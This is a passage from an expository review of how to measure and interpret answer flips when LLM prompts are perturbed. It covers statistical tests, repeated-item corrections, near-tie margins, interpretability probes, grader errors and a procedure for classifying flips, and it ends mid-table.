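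Singh also compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of storing a model's weights in 4 bits. Both tune the compressed model on a small sample of text. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ over five such samples. Switching from GPTQ to AWQ changed 9.12% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. In total, 17.66% of the results changed, although the average scores differed by 0.58 points.

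GPTQ scored higher than AWQ with four of the five tuning samples, by up to 2.2 points, but AWQ scored 2.3 points higher with the fifth. Singh chose this case because it is easy to read. It is the most extreme of eight, but the higher-scoring method also changed with the tuning sample in four of the other seven. Showing that the two methods are equivalent within 2 points would take about 3,800 problems. Singh gives 2,730 because the paper uses a less demanding formula.

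The paper then examines 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original. None of the claims came with a margin declared in advance or with the item-by-item results behind it. Five included too little information to assess. By Singh's formula, ten of the other eleven had enough items for a 2-point margin, so the main weakness was reporting rather than sample size. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010, or about 2,780 by the standard formula.

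Singh proposes five rules for reporting such comparisons:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate next to the net change.
4. State how many items the study used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for every item.

These rules apply equally well to prompt studies, but the flip rates from compression don't carry over. Researchers need a pilot study to measure the flip rate for their own model and perturbation, because they can't guess it from a benchmark's difficulty. Among the compressed models, the median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on the harder GPQA, so MMLU needed nearly three times as many items.

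### Several versions of the same item

The formulas above assume that items are independent and that each contributes one comparison, but prompt studies often test several versions of each item. Suppose ten paraphrases all flip the same items as the 60/50 perturbation. Pooling them gives 600 losses and 500 gains, which lowers p from 0.39 to about 0.003 even though the extra paraphrases add no evidence.

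Real paraphrases don't agree that closely, but they share a question and usually the same baseline run. If the model got that question right by luck at baseline, several paraphrases may each record a negative flip. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of results per item and ρ is the correlation between results for the same item. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. With ten paraphrases per item and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 10,000 comparisons give about as much information as 2,700 independent ones.

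Treating responses to the same prompt as independent can make a study look far more precise than it is. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, did this with 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. It later calculated a design effect of 5.15, which means the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones and the confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main effects were large enough that their direction did not change.

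A simple remedy is to resample whole items. For a test of 1,000 items, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, keeps every version of each drawn item together, and calculates the net change. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the net change depends on which items were in the test. Questions that share a reading passage should also stay together, as they do in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. Near-duplicate questions cause the same problem because each adds little information beyond the first, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out.

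Resampling can't make up for having very few items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 84 responses for each of 20 items. One effect had a p-value of 0.025 in the ordinary analysis and 0.18 in an analysis that resampled by item. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result because a few unusual resamples had made the 0.18 unstable and the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of all resamples. That is a fair reason to distrust the 0.18, but the effect is still based on only 20 items, and collecting more responses to them wouldn't change that.

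### Many perturbations

A researcher who tests 20 harmless perturbations at the 5% level has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Holm correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Results count as significant until the first multiplied p-value that exceeds 0.05.

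With the Holm correction, one of Nam and colleagues' results would no longer be significant. On one dataset, they ran 16 McNemar tests, eight for reworded questions and eight for reordered answer options with extra filler choices. Reordering the options and adding fillers made 103 of Qwen2-VL's correct BI-RADS answers wrong and 68 of its wrong answers correct, for a p-value of about 0.009. Ten of the other p-values are smaller, so the correction multiplies this one by six, which raises it to about 0.055.

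However, if we treat the eight reordering tests as a separate group, Holm multiplies the same p-value by only two, and it stays significant at about 0.018. Similarly, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) had a result that was significant only when the correction left out robustness checks and repeated tests. The paper argues that a study shouldn't lose a finding because it also checked that finding in other ways. That is reasonable, but researchers should choose the groups before they see the p-values, or they can pick whichever grouping favors their result. They should also count every comparison they made, including those they don't report, as recommended in *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models.

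A single test, rather than many, can check whether any of several wordings changes accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two versions of the same prompts. A significant result shows that at least one version differs from the others, and McNemar's tests with a Holm correction can then identify which versions differ. Like McNemar's test, Cochran's Q can miss wordings that flip many answers evenly in both directions.

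## Which prompts flip, and what does this show about the model's reasoning?

Answers flip most often on questions where the model was already unsure. Flips are otherwise hard to predict. Ambiguous questions don't flip more than clear ones, different models flip on different questions, and models predict their own flips poorly. Asking a model to reason before it answers usually reduces flips, which suggests that many flips come from mistakes on problems the model can solve.

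### Uncertain answers

Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text in front of questions and tested two possible predictors of change on GPT-5.4. One was the model's uncertainty, measured as s₀(1 − s₀), where s₀ is the probability that the model answers an item correctly without the added text. This measure is highest when the model gets the item right half the time.

Across 1,690 questions, uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the squared change in correctness probability. Using the same baseline runs for both measurements inflated that figure, because uncertain questions vary more between runs by chance. With separate runs for each measurement, the correlation fell to 0.21. Random variation in so few runs would have limited it to about 0.43, so the link is real but moderate.

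The same added text can also change the probability of a right answer more when the model is uncertain. For example, text that adds 1 to the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in log-odds, where both changes are equal, and the correlation was still 0.21.

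Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change, but baseline accuracy may still predict it. The uncertainty measure gives the same value to a question with a 10% chance of a right answer and one with a 90% chance, even though accuracy has much more room to rise on the first and to fall on the second.

The other possible predictor was ambiguity. Three language models checked each question for missing information or more than one reasonable interpretation. All three flagged 5.3% of the questions, and 57.9% received no flags. The number of flags didn't predict the size or direction of the change, so badly written questions don't seem to explain the instability. However, the models checked the questions with little or no reasoning and may have missed subtle ambiguities.

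### Nearly tied options

On multiple-choice questions, negative flips cluster where two options had nearly the same probability. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tested six open models on 3,360 French questions, each with a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one. The edits introduced keyboard typos, removed accents or removed apostrophes. In the more heavily edited version, typos or missing accents affected about 10% of the words, or missing apostrophes affected about 5%. The models wrote no reasoning, and software took the most probable option as the answer.

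One question required dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. Qwen3 14B correctly chose 300 and still chose it when a few accents were missing, although the probability of that option had already changed. When one more word lost its accents, the model chose a different option.

For every question that a model got right in the original spelling, the study calculated the margin, the probability of the top option minus that of the runner-up. It then sorted these questions into four equal groups by margin. The table shows the results for the heavier edits.

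| Model | Negative flips (% of all items) | Positive flips (% of all items) | Share of negative flips in the quarter with the smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.4 | 1.6 | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.7 | 1.4 | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.4 | 1.7 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3 | 4.0 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 2.3 | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7 | 2.1 | 87% |

With the lighter edits, the quarter with the smallest margins contained between 73% and 97% of the negative flips. If margins made no difference, it would have contained 25%.

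Flips cluster on nearly tied questions partly because of the scoring, since a small shift in the probabilities can flip only those questions. The clustering therefore shows that most of the shifts were small. Over a third of Gemma 3 4B's negative flips were on questions where its original answer had a clearer lead, so it had more large shifts.

The published counts imply that the heavier edits flipped only 11% to 22% of the questions in the quarter with the smallest margins. A researcher can therefore use margins to find the questions at risk, but not to tell which of them will flip.

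The study also deleted the misspelled words to test whether they mislead models or just carry less information. Over all questions, a misspelled word was more useful than no word. On the negative flips of the two smaller Gemma models, however, the right answer did better with the misspelled words deleted. The misspellings may have pointed toward a wrong answer, but these questions were selected because the misspelled version had done badly, so regression to the mean would make almost any other version look better.

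Early uncertainty is a weaker guide when the model writes a long answer, because the model has many later chances to make a mistake or correct one. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tracked token probabilities while six models wrote programs, and used early uncertainty to predict which programs would fail. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

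### Different models, different questions

Which questions flip seems to depend on the particular model. Wordings that confused language models in general would flip the same questions across models, but the correlation between models in Zhang and colleagues' tests was near zero. On MMLU-Pro, only about eight of the 50 questions that lost the most in one model were also among the 50 that lost the most in another, compared with about five expected by chance.

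The changes in Gemma 4 12B and in the version further trained to follow instructions had a correlation of 0.01, even though the two models share most of what they learned from text. A list of fragile questions may therefore be out of date as soon as a developer retrains the model.

### Whether models can foresee their own flips

A model that could identify its fragile answers could warn users about them. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested this ability by showing models a prompt and an edited version and asking whether the edit would change their answer. To check the predictions, the researchers ran each version several times and compared the most common answers.

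In one example, a short misleading statement was added to an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts its own flips. If a model flips on 5% of questions, it can score 95% by always predicting no flip. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best fixed guess and call the difference "skill". Across nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior, including whether it will flip, the best of 18 models had an average skill of 0.147.

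They describe 0.147 as far from the maximum of 1, but the real maximum is lower. If a fixed guess scores 0.7, perfect predictions would add only 0.3. The models therefore achieved a larger share of the possible gain than 0.147 out of 1, although they still made many mistakes.

Training improved the predictions, and general knowledge of how language models respond to edits could explain much of the improvement. The models apparently didn't improve by gaining insight into themselves, since a trained Qwen model predicted how often a Llama model would flip better than the trained Llama model did. The results are mixed, though, because a model did have an advantage in predicting itself in one other pairing.

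Some of these edits added false facts or new instructions, which may be good reasons to change an answer. A model might be better or worse at predicting the effect of a typo than the effect of edits like these.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, found that models can also fail to predict the effect of deleting a single word. They deleted one earlier word at a time from the text a model was continuing and noted when this changed its most probable next word. They then asked the same model whether the deletion would make a difference. For deletions that did change the next word, the model wrongly answered no 11% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

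Many of these cases may also be near-ties. In one, the model's top choice was "complete" at 14.4%, just ahead of "significant" at 12.1%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier cut "complete" to 8.5%, so "significant" became the top choice, a change that a person would also have trouble predicting.

### Reasoning before answering

Written reasoning can make answers much more stable. Adding meaningless text changed GPT-4.1's results much less when Zhang and colleagues asked it to think step by step than when they asked for an answer with a brief explanation, as in their main test. The table shows, in percentage points, their two measures, instability (the average size of the change per question) and worst-tail degradation (the average loss on the worst-hit tenth).

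| Benchmark | Instability, brief explanation | Instability, step by step | Worst tail, brief explanation | Worst tail, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by only 3.2 points, so the model didn't become more stable just because it had fewer mistakes left to correct. The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. By writing out steps, the model can catch an arithmetic error, but it is less likely to recover a fact it has misremembered.

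One pair of responses suggests why the order matters. GPT-5.4, without reasoning, had to calculate 22 ÷ 2 + 9, and it wrongly chose 19 at first both with and without the meaningless text. Without the text, it reached 20 in its explanation and corrected its choice. With the text, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The answer flipped because the model corrected its initial mistake in only one of the two responses. A model that works through the steps first is less likely to make its explanation fit an answer it has already given.

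Models with adjustable reasoning show a similar pattern up to a point. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures on MMLU-Pro, even though the model used an average of only about 130 reasoning tokens per question. Going from medium to high effort didn't further reduce worst-tail degradation in either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and some questions still got much worse.

In programming, Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes harms, depending on the model, the task and the kind of edit. It can help a model plan, but it also adds steps at which a small difference can lead to a different solution.

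In one example, a model had to write a program that schedules tasks by start time and length. Given the original description, it wrote one that puts all the tasks in a queue sorted by length. When the description had irregular capitalization, it wrote one that simulates a clock instead. Both programs are wrong as printed in the paper. The first ignores start times, and the second never stops because it never removes a finished task from its list. A flip count would therefore record no change, even though the capitalization changed the whole approach.

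### The effect of training

Zhang and colleagues also tracked instability through the training of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released copies from many stages. They used MMLU and measured the probability of the right option directly. Sensitivity to meaningless text appeared during pretraining, when the model learns from a large body of general text, and grew as accuracy improved. Fine-tuning on example answers then changed accuracy only modestly but made the model much less stable. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer some responses over others, raised both accuracy and instability.

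More accuracy doesn't have to mean much more instability. The developers had trained three copies of the same early model on different data:

| Training data | Accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 25.4 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 43.1 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Questions and answers, and general text | 44.9 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Final mixture | 47.4 | 6.9 | 22.1 |

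The copy trained on mathematics and code gained almost 18 points of accuracy, while its instability barely increased. Training on problem solving may make answers more stable, but the table includes only one copy per mixture. The early model's accuracy is also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its instability mostly reflects changes from one guess to another.

### Looking inside the model

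Other researchers have examined models' internal calculations to find what causes flips. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

The logit lens applies this final conversion to an earlier layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. If h is the hidden state at some layer and W is the matrix that the model uses for the conversion, then:

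prediction at that layer = softmax(W × h)

Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Running the logit lens on an original prompt and a perturbed one shows at which layer their top predictions first differ.

Activation patching tests which hidden states cause a flip. The researcher runs the model on the perturbed prompt but replaces some of its hidden states with those from the original prompt. If replacing them at one layer restores the right answer, the information that determines the answer passes through those states.

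Han and colleagues studied three small open models solving arithmetic word problems with changed names or number formats. They applied the logit lens to all 677 pairs of problems and patching to the first 60 negative flips in each model.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Average layer of first difference, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
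| Average layer of first difference, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Right answer restored by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Best rate of repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| Type assigned | Distributed | Localized | Entangled |

In all three models, the predictions separated about two layers earlier on average when the answer flipped. But the two groups overlapped a lot, so the layer is a poor predictor of whether the answer to a single problem will flip (AUROC 0.54 to 0.61). Han and colleagues also measured how often the gap between the two predictions widened from one layer to the next. This measure predicted flips best for Mistral (AUROC 0.68) and was only slightly better than guessing for Qwen (0.56).

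The researchers classify failures into three types. A localized failure passes through a narrow part of the model, so patching can fix it. Distributed and entangled failures are spread across many layers. To tell these two apart, the researchers switched off one component of one layer at a time. In a distributed failure, switching off attention, which moves information between tokens, restores the right answer more often than switching off the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The opposite is true in an entangled failure.

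The evidence for the types is thin. Each model received a single type, so the labels describe models rather than individual flips. Llama's failures count as localized even though patching didn't fix 17 of its 60. The distinction between the other two types depends on differences of five or six answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. Switching off attention restored 27 of Mistral's answers and switching off the feed-forward part restored 21, while for Qwen the numbers were 24 and 29.

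It is also surprising that patching restored Qwen's original answer in none of the 60 tests. Han and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the tokens that differed between the two prompts. Doing this before the first layer would recreate the original prompt, so patching at an early layer should often restore the original answer. Patching may have failed because "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, which would misalign everything after them. If so, the result reflects a limit of the method rather than how Qwen works.

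To test their classification of failures, Han and colleagues tried to repair the models. Their most successful method corrected the hidden states by adding the average difference between original and perturbed prompts. It fixed 27 of Llama's 222 failures (12%), 14 of Qwen's 195 (7%) and 16 of Mistral's 305 (5%). They had predicted that localized failures, the type they found in Llama, would be the easiest to fix, and Llama did have the highest repair rate. But with three models, Llama had a one in three chance of ranking first by luck, and the difference between Llama and Qwen isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09).

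Switching off the feed-forward part of a single layer restored the right answer in 46 of the 60 Llama failures, and on average about five different layers worked for each problem. Since removing any one of several parts could correct the answer, the model was probably already close to choosing the right one in some of these failures.

### Is a flip rate of 63.1% possible?

Changing number formats, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", caused negative flips in Mistral 7B on 63.1% of problems, while changing names caused them on 27.3%. A negative flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the negative flip rate can't exceed baseline accuracy.

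The rates are shares of all pairs, so they correspond to flips in 212 of the 336 pairs with changed number formats and 93 of the 341 pairs with changed names. These add up to 305, the number of Mistral failures in the repair test. Mistral must therefore have solved at least 63.1% of the 336 original problems and at most 36.9% of their changed versions.

The 63% figure is arithmetically possible but hard to believe, and it is hard to check because Han and colleagues don't report baseline accuracy. If Mistral solved 70% of the original problems, changing "$5" to "5 dollars" made 90% of its right answers wrong. Even if it solved all of them, the change made 63% of its answers wrong.

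Grading errors could explain some of these flips. If a problem that says "5 dollars" leads the model to write "18 dollars" where it used to write "18", a strict grader may count a correct answer as wrong. To check this, researchers would need to read the responses and report all four outcomes, including wrong answers that became right. Until then, the results for changed names are safer to rely on. Any grading errors would also affect the internal analysis, because researchers would be searching for the cause of reasoning failures that didn't happen.

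### Suppressing a single word

Jiang and colleagues changed how a model processes one word while leaving the prompt itself intact. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. Software removes each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much this changes the probability of the response.
3. The model reviews the words, starting with the most influential, and judges whether its response depends on each one. It stops at the first word that it considers irrelevant.
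4. Software sets the stored attention data for that word to zero, and the model answers again.

On arithmetic word problems where the software suppressed a word, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. Of its answers, 13.5% went from wrong to right, 4.6% went from right to wrong, and 4.9% changed from one wrong answer to another. In 29.4% of cases, the model's reasoning changed in substance, for example because it used a different operation.

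Irrelevant words may have been interfering with the model's reasoning, since it mattered which one was suppressed. Suppressing the most influential irrelevant word gained 8.9 points, compared with 3.3 for another chosen at random. But even the random choice helped, so some of the gain may come from disturbing the model in almost any way.

When the model answered each of these problems ten times with sampling and no suppression, it was right at least once on 93.9% of them. It could therefore probably already produce most of the corrected answers.

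The gains were also much smaller in larger models, at 1.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 1.8 for Gemma 3 27B. Most of the suppressed words were connectives, pronouns and articles, but some were negations, and suppressing those can change a question's meaning. The instructions for judging words also described common words as almost always filler, so the model's judgments partly reflected those instructions.

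### Three readings of a flip

A flip shows that the answer depended on something that shouldn't matter. Researchers can interpret that in at least three ways.

The model may rely on surface features, having learned to associate certain phrasings with certain answers instead of working the problem out. Han and colleagues begin from this concern, and their number-format results would be strong evidence for it if the grading is reliable.

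Alternatively, the model may have a sound method that it applies unreliably. Step-by-step reasoning improves its performance, which supports this reading because a model that had only memorized phrasings would gain little from writing out the steps. The 93.9% success rate over ten tries also supports it.

Alternatively, the model's top two answers may have been nearly tied, and the edit happened to change which one came out ahead. The French results fit this explanation well, as does the earlier finding that, in four of six models, changing the batch size flipped about as many answers as changing the date.

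The near-tie reading is compatible with the other two because it describes the probabilities just before the flip without explaining why they were close. A model may give two answers similar probabilities because it is guessing, because two misleading cues favor different answers, or because its method works only about half the time.

Near-ties also don't explain all the flips. Meaningless text lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on its worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions by 26 points, and uncertainty predicted the size of the changes only moderately. Surface features in the usual sense can't easily explain those losses either, because random letters have no familiar association with any answer. The lack of overlap between models also counts against the idea that they rely on cues they all learned from similar text, although each model could have learned its own cues.

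Several tests would help to separate the readings:

| Test | Surface features | Sound method, applied unreliably | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both versions many times | One version is usually right and the other usually wrong | Both are usually right, with occasional slips | Both are right about half the time |
| Try other harmless edits | Only edits to the same feature flip the answer | Slips occur with any edit | Many unrelated edits flip the answer |
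| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Little improvement | Large improvement | Improvement only if the steps settle the choice |
| Change the facts or numbers so that a new answer is right | Often fails when the wording stays familiar | Usually succeeds | Depends on why the options were close |

Repeated runs are the best first test because they need no access to the model's internals. With greedy decoding, they give the same answer every time even when two options are nearly tied, so the options' probabilities can be used instead. None of the tests is decisive alone. For instance, a model that relies on surface features may also improve when asked to reason step by step, if the request leads it to use a method it wouldn't otherwise have tried.

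### Why a positive flip doesn't prove sound reasoning

When an edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model was sometimes able to solve the problem already. The right answer alone can't show this, though, because a random switch away from a wrong option can also produce the right one.

In the French test, misspelling the questions changed about 55 of Qwen3 8B's answers from wrong to right, even though misspellings can't teach a model anything. Running a spelling checker over the same heavily edited questions corrected 83 wrong answers but made 52 right ones wrong. Many of those 52 were probably right only because of a misspelling.

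A correct explanation is better evidence, but it can leave out the step that matters. GPT-5.4 was asked which vowel in a list of letters has no vertical axis of symmetry. Given the question alone, it chose Z, which lacks this symmetry but is a consonant. With meaningless text in front of the question, it chose E, the right answer. It correctly explained that E lacks this symmetry, but it didn't mention Z. The model may have used the requirement that the answer be a vowel, or it may just have picked the other letter that fit the symmetry condition.

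To find out, a researcher could ask similar questions with different letters, including a tempting consonant each time. If the model avoids the consonants over many runs, with and without the added text, it probably understands the condition. If it sometimes picks them, the positive flip was at least partly luck.

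## How should flips be classified?

A flip can come from a faulty grader, an edit that changed the question, chance, or a real effect of the perturbation. The procedure below combines practices from several studies to tell these apart:

1. Rule out measurement faults, such as a correct answer that the grader failed to find.
2. Rule out edits that changed the right answer or removed information needed to reach it.
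3. Separate persistent flips, which recur over many runs, from chance flips.
4. Record the direction of the flip and what changed in the response.

The order matters because repeated runs don't expose a bad grader or a bad edit. A grader that rejects dollar signs will reject them on every run, so the resulting flip will look persistent. Reading responses comes last because it takes the most work.

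### Measurement faults

Singh found a large scoring error while testing compressed models. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 1,000 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, and the test software used two filters to find the final answers. On the same outputs, the strict filter gave an accuracy of 0.232 and the flexible one gave 0.566. The strict filter found no answer in 617 responses, 336 of which another check rated as correct. The model had written "$18" where the filter accepted only "18".

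On a smaller set of 200 outputs, switching from the flexible filter to the strict one changed 91 results (45.5%), all from right to wrong. Compressing the model changed an average of 28.7% of results.

A bad filter creates flips only when the perturbation changes how the model writes its answer. If a reworded problem led this model to leave out the dollar sign, the strict filter would record a positive flip even though the answer was the same. The filter can also hide flips, because if it can't parse the response to either version, it marks both wrong. Researchers should therefore correct the grader and rescore every response, not just the ones that flipped.

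A wrong reference answer reverses the direction of a flip. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to compute 22 ÷ 2 + 9, it correctly answered 20, but it answered 19 when meaningless text came before the question. If the reference answer had wrongly been 19, the same two responses would count as a positive flip. Whoever classifies the flips should solve the problem before accepting the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues instructed their error-labeling model to accept it.

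A response that reaches a length limit before giving an answer usually counts as wrong. For example, the insurance-form agents that Arora and Liu built fail automatically after 55 steps. A flip caused by such a limit shows that the agent took too long, not that it reached a wrong conclusion. Rerunning it with a higher limit can show which answer it would have given.

Refusals also need their own label, because a model that refuses a question may be able to answer it correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid refusals by removing questions with keywords that might trigger safety policies, which cut GPQA-Diamond from 198 questions to 190. But refusing is correct in some tasks, such as Arora and Liu's, where agents must stop and report the problem when a patient's record contains an error.

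### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in their instructions and often in the format of the options and answers, but the questions stayed the same.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B was first scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma's responses with the reference answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Some templates asked for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, which may have made the probabilities of the bare options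 a poor guide to what the model would write.

The problem is specific to crude automatic scoring. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, software that recognizes equivalent expressions gave about the same results as the language model judge.

This is good evidence that average accuracy depends less on the template than earlier studies suggested. It doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because gains and losses cancel in the average. Hua and colleagues also had three people grade one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. They take this as further evidence that templates matter little, but the other 27% of questions had both right and wrong answers, and on GPQA-Diamond the share was 48%.

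Those shares count any change among 12 templates, so they are higher than the flip rate between two. The flip rate between two templates can be estimated from Fleiss' kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that is 1 when the results always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If a is the model's accuracy, then:

flip rate between two templates = (1 − κ) × 2a(1 − a)

On ARC-Challenge, κ was 0.77 and Gemma's accuracy was about 90%, which gives a flip rate of about 4%. The estimate is rough because it is based on 50 questions, but it is several times the typical difference in accuracy between templates. People graded these answers, so a bad filter can't explain the flips.

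Zhang and colleagues also used a language model as the grader, so a bad filter can't explain the flips they found either.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, avoid answer matching altogether by studying the probability of the right answer. They compared 12 templates with the same meaning and derived an approximate limit on how much the log of this probability can change between two of them:

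change in log probability ≤ gradient × distance

The gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the model's hidden state, and the distance is how far apart the two prompts' hidden states are. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the model doesn't bring prompts with the same meaning to the same hidden state.

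This only partly answers Hua and colleagues. A high limit allows a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs, and a change in probability flips an answer only if another option becomes more probable than the right one. Hua and colleagues also object to scoring by probability. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

When the output is a program, researchers can run it and check the results. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) checks each program with a fixed set of numerical tests rather than a text filter or a language model.

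For most other tasks, a language model judge is the practical choice, but its verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. One judge made the same choice under both sets on 8 of 10 questions, and the other on 7 of 10. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is more subjective than matching an answer to a key. It still makes sense to keep the judge's instructions fixed and check a sample of its verdicts by hand. Arora and Liu checked the judge's verdicts on 184 of their agents' stated reasons for stopping and agreed with every one.

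### Edits that changed the question

A model may be right to change its answer if an edit changes the correct answer. Tran checked for such edits by having Llama 3.3 70B judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts.

| Type of edit | Pairs judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Layout, such as line breaks | 100% |
| Equivalent conventions, such as "for example" for "e.g." | 100% |
| Padding, such as quotation marks around the text | 100% |
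| Words, such as typos and synonyms | 74% |
| Average of all edits meant to preserve meaning | 67% |
| Edits that change the content (a control) | 15% |

The low score for the control shows that the judge didn't approve everything. But it also rejected many edits that people can read easily, such as letters replaced by look-alikes. It may have been too lenient at times as well, since it accepted a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". The paper prints only the start of the rewrite, so the rest may have restored the meaning, but that seems unlikely. The six source texts are also a poor guide to edits of real benchmark questions.

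Romanou and colleagues more usefully asked whether an edit leaves the right answer unchanged and keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples of each type of edit on each benchmark, and three experts also checked 35 examples of each of the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the cases passed.

The gap between 74% and 99.8% arises partly because the questions differ. Putting a persona or an emotional phrase in front of a question can change the message without changing the right answer. Tran's judge often rejected such edits, although robustness studies are meant to detect the flips that follow them. Conversely, a synonym can keep the dictionary meaning but remove necessary information, as when Kostić and colleagues' software changed Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities".

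Reviewers should check the edit behind every flip, even when the pass rate is high, because bad edits are more likely than good ones to cause flips. Suppose 1% of edits change the right answer and the model answers each of those edited questions correctly. If the total flip rate is 4%, a quarter of the flips come from bad edits. Reviewers should preferably check the edits before seeing the model's answers, since knowing that an answer changed makes it tempting to find a reason in the wording.

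### Persistent flips and chance flips

The next step is to run both versions of the prompt many times and compare the difference in their results with the chance flip rate. Reading the responses can't replace this, because an arithmetic mistake made by chance looks like one caused by the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed errors only on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points between 20 runs without the added text and 20 runs with it. This removes most but not all chance flips. If the model's true accuracy on a question is 50% in both conditions, a difference that large will still occur about 15% of the time. With hundreds of questions, some will be selected only by luck, so borderline cases need new runs or the label "unclear".

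### What changed in the response

For flips that pass these checks, Zhang and colleagues use five labels for what went wrong in the incorrect response. The examples come from GPT-5.4.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | The model answered a different question | It chose Z when asked about vowels |
| Wrong fact | It relied on a false claim | It placed Napoli, not Liverpool, second in a football group |
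| Wrong rule | It used an incorrect method or principle | It included overhead in a short-term minimum price |
| Wrong calculation | It used the right method but made a slip | It added 11 and 9 and got 19 |
| Other or unclear | No other label fits | |

Each response gets the first label that fits, so one that misreads the question and makes an arithmetic error counts as "wrong problem". "Wrong calculation" includes picking the wrong option after a correct derivation. A separate label for changes in the final answer alone would be better, because the reasoning in those cases was sound.

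For each question, GPT-5.5 compared the right and wrong responses in five random pairs and labeled each pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each label, for errors that appeared with the meaningless text ("new") and errors that disappeared with it ("fixed").

| Error | MMLU-Pro new | MMLU-Pro fixed | GPQA new | GPQA fixed | Humanity's Last Exam new | Humanity's Last Exam fixed | SimpleQA new | SimpleQA fixed |
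|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | 6.3 | 21.1 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
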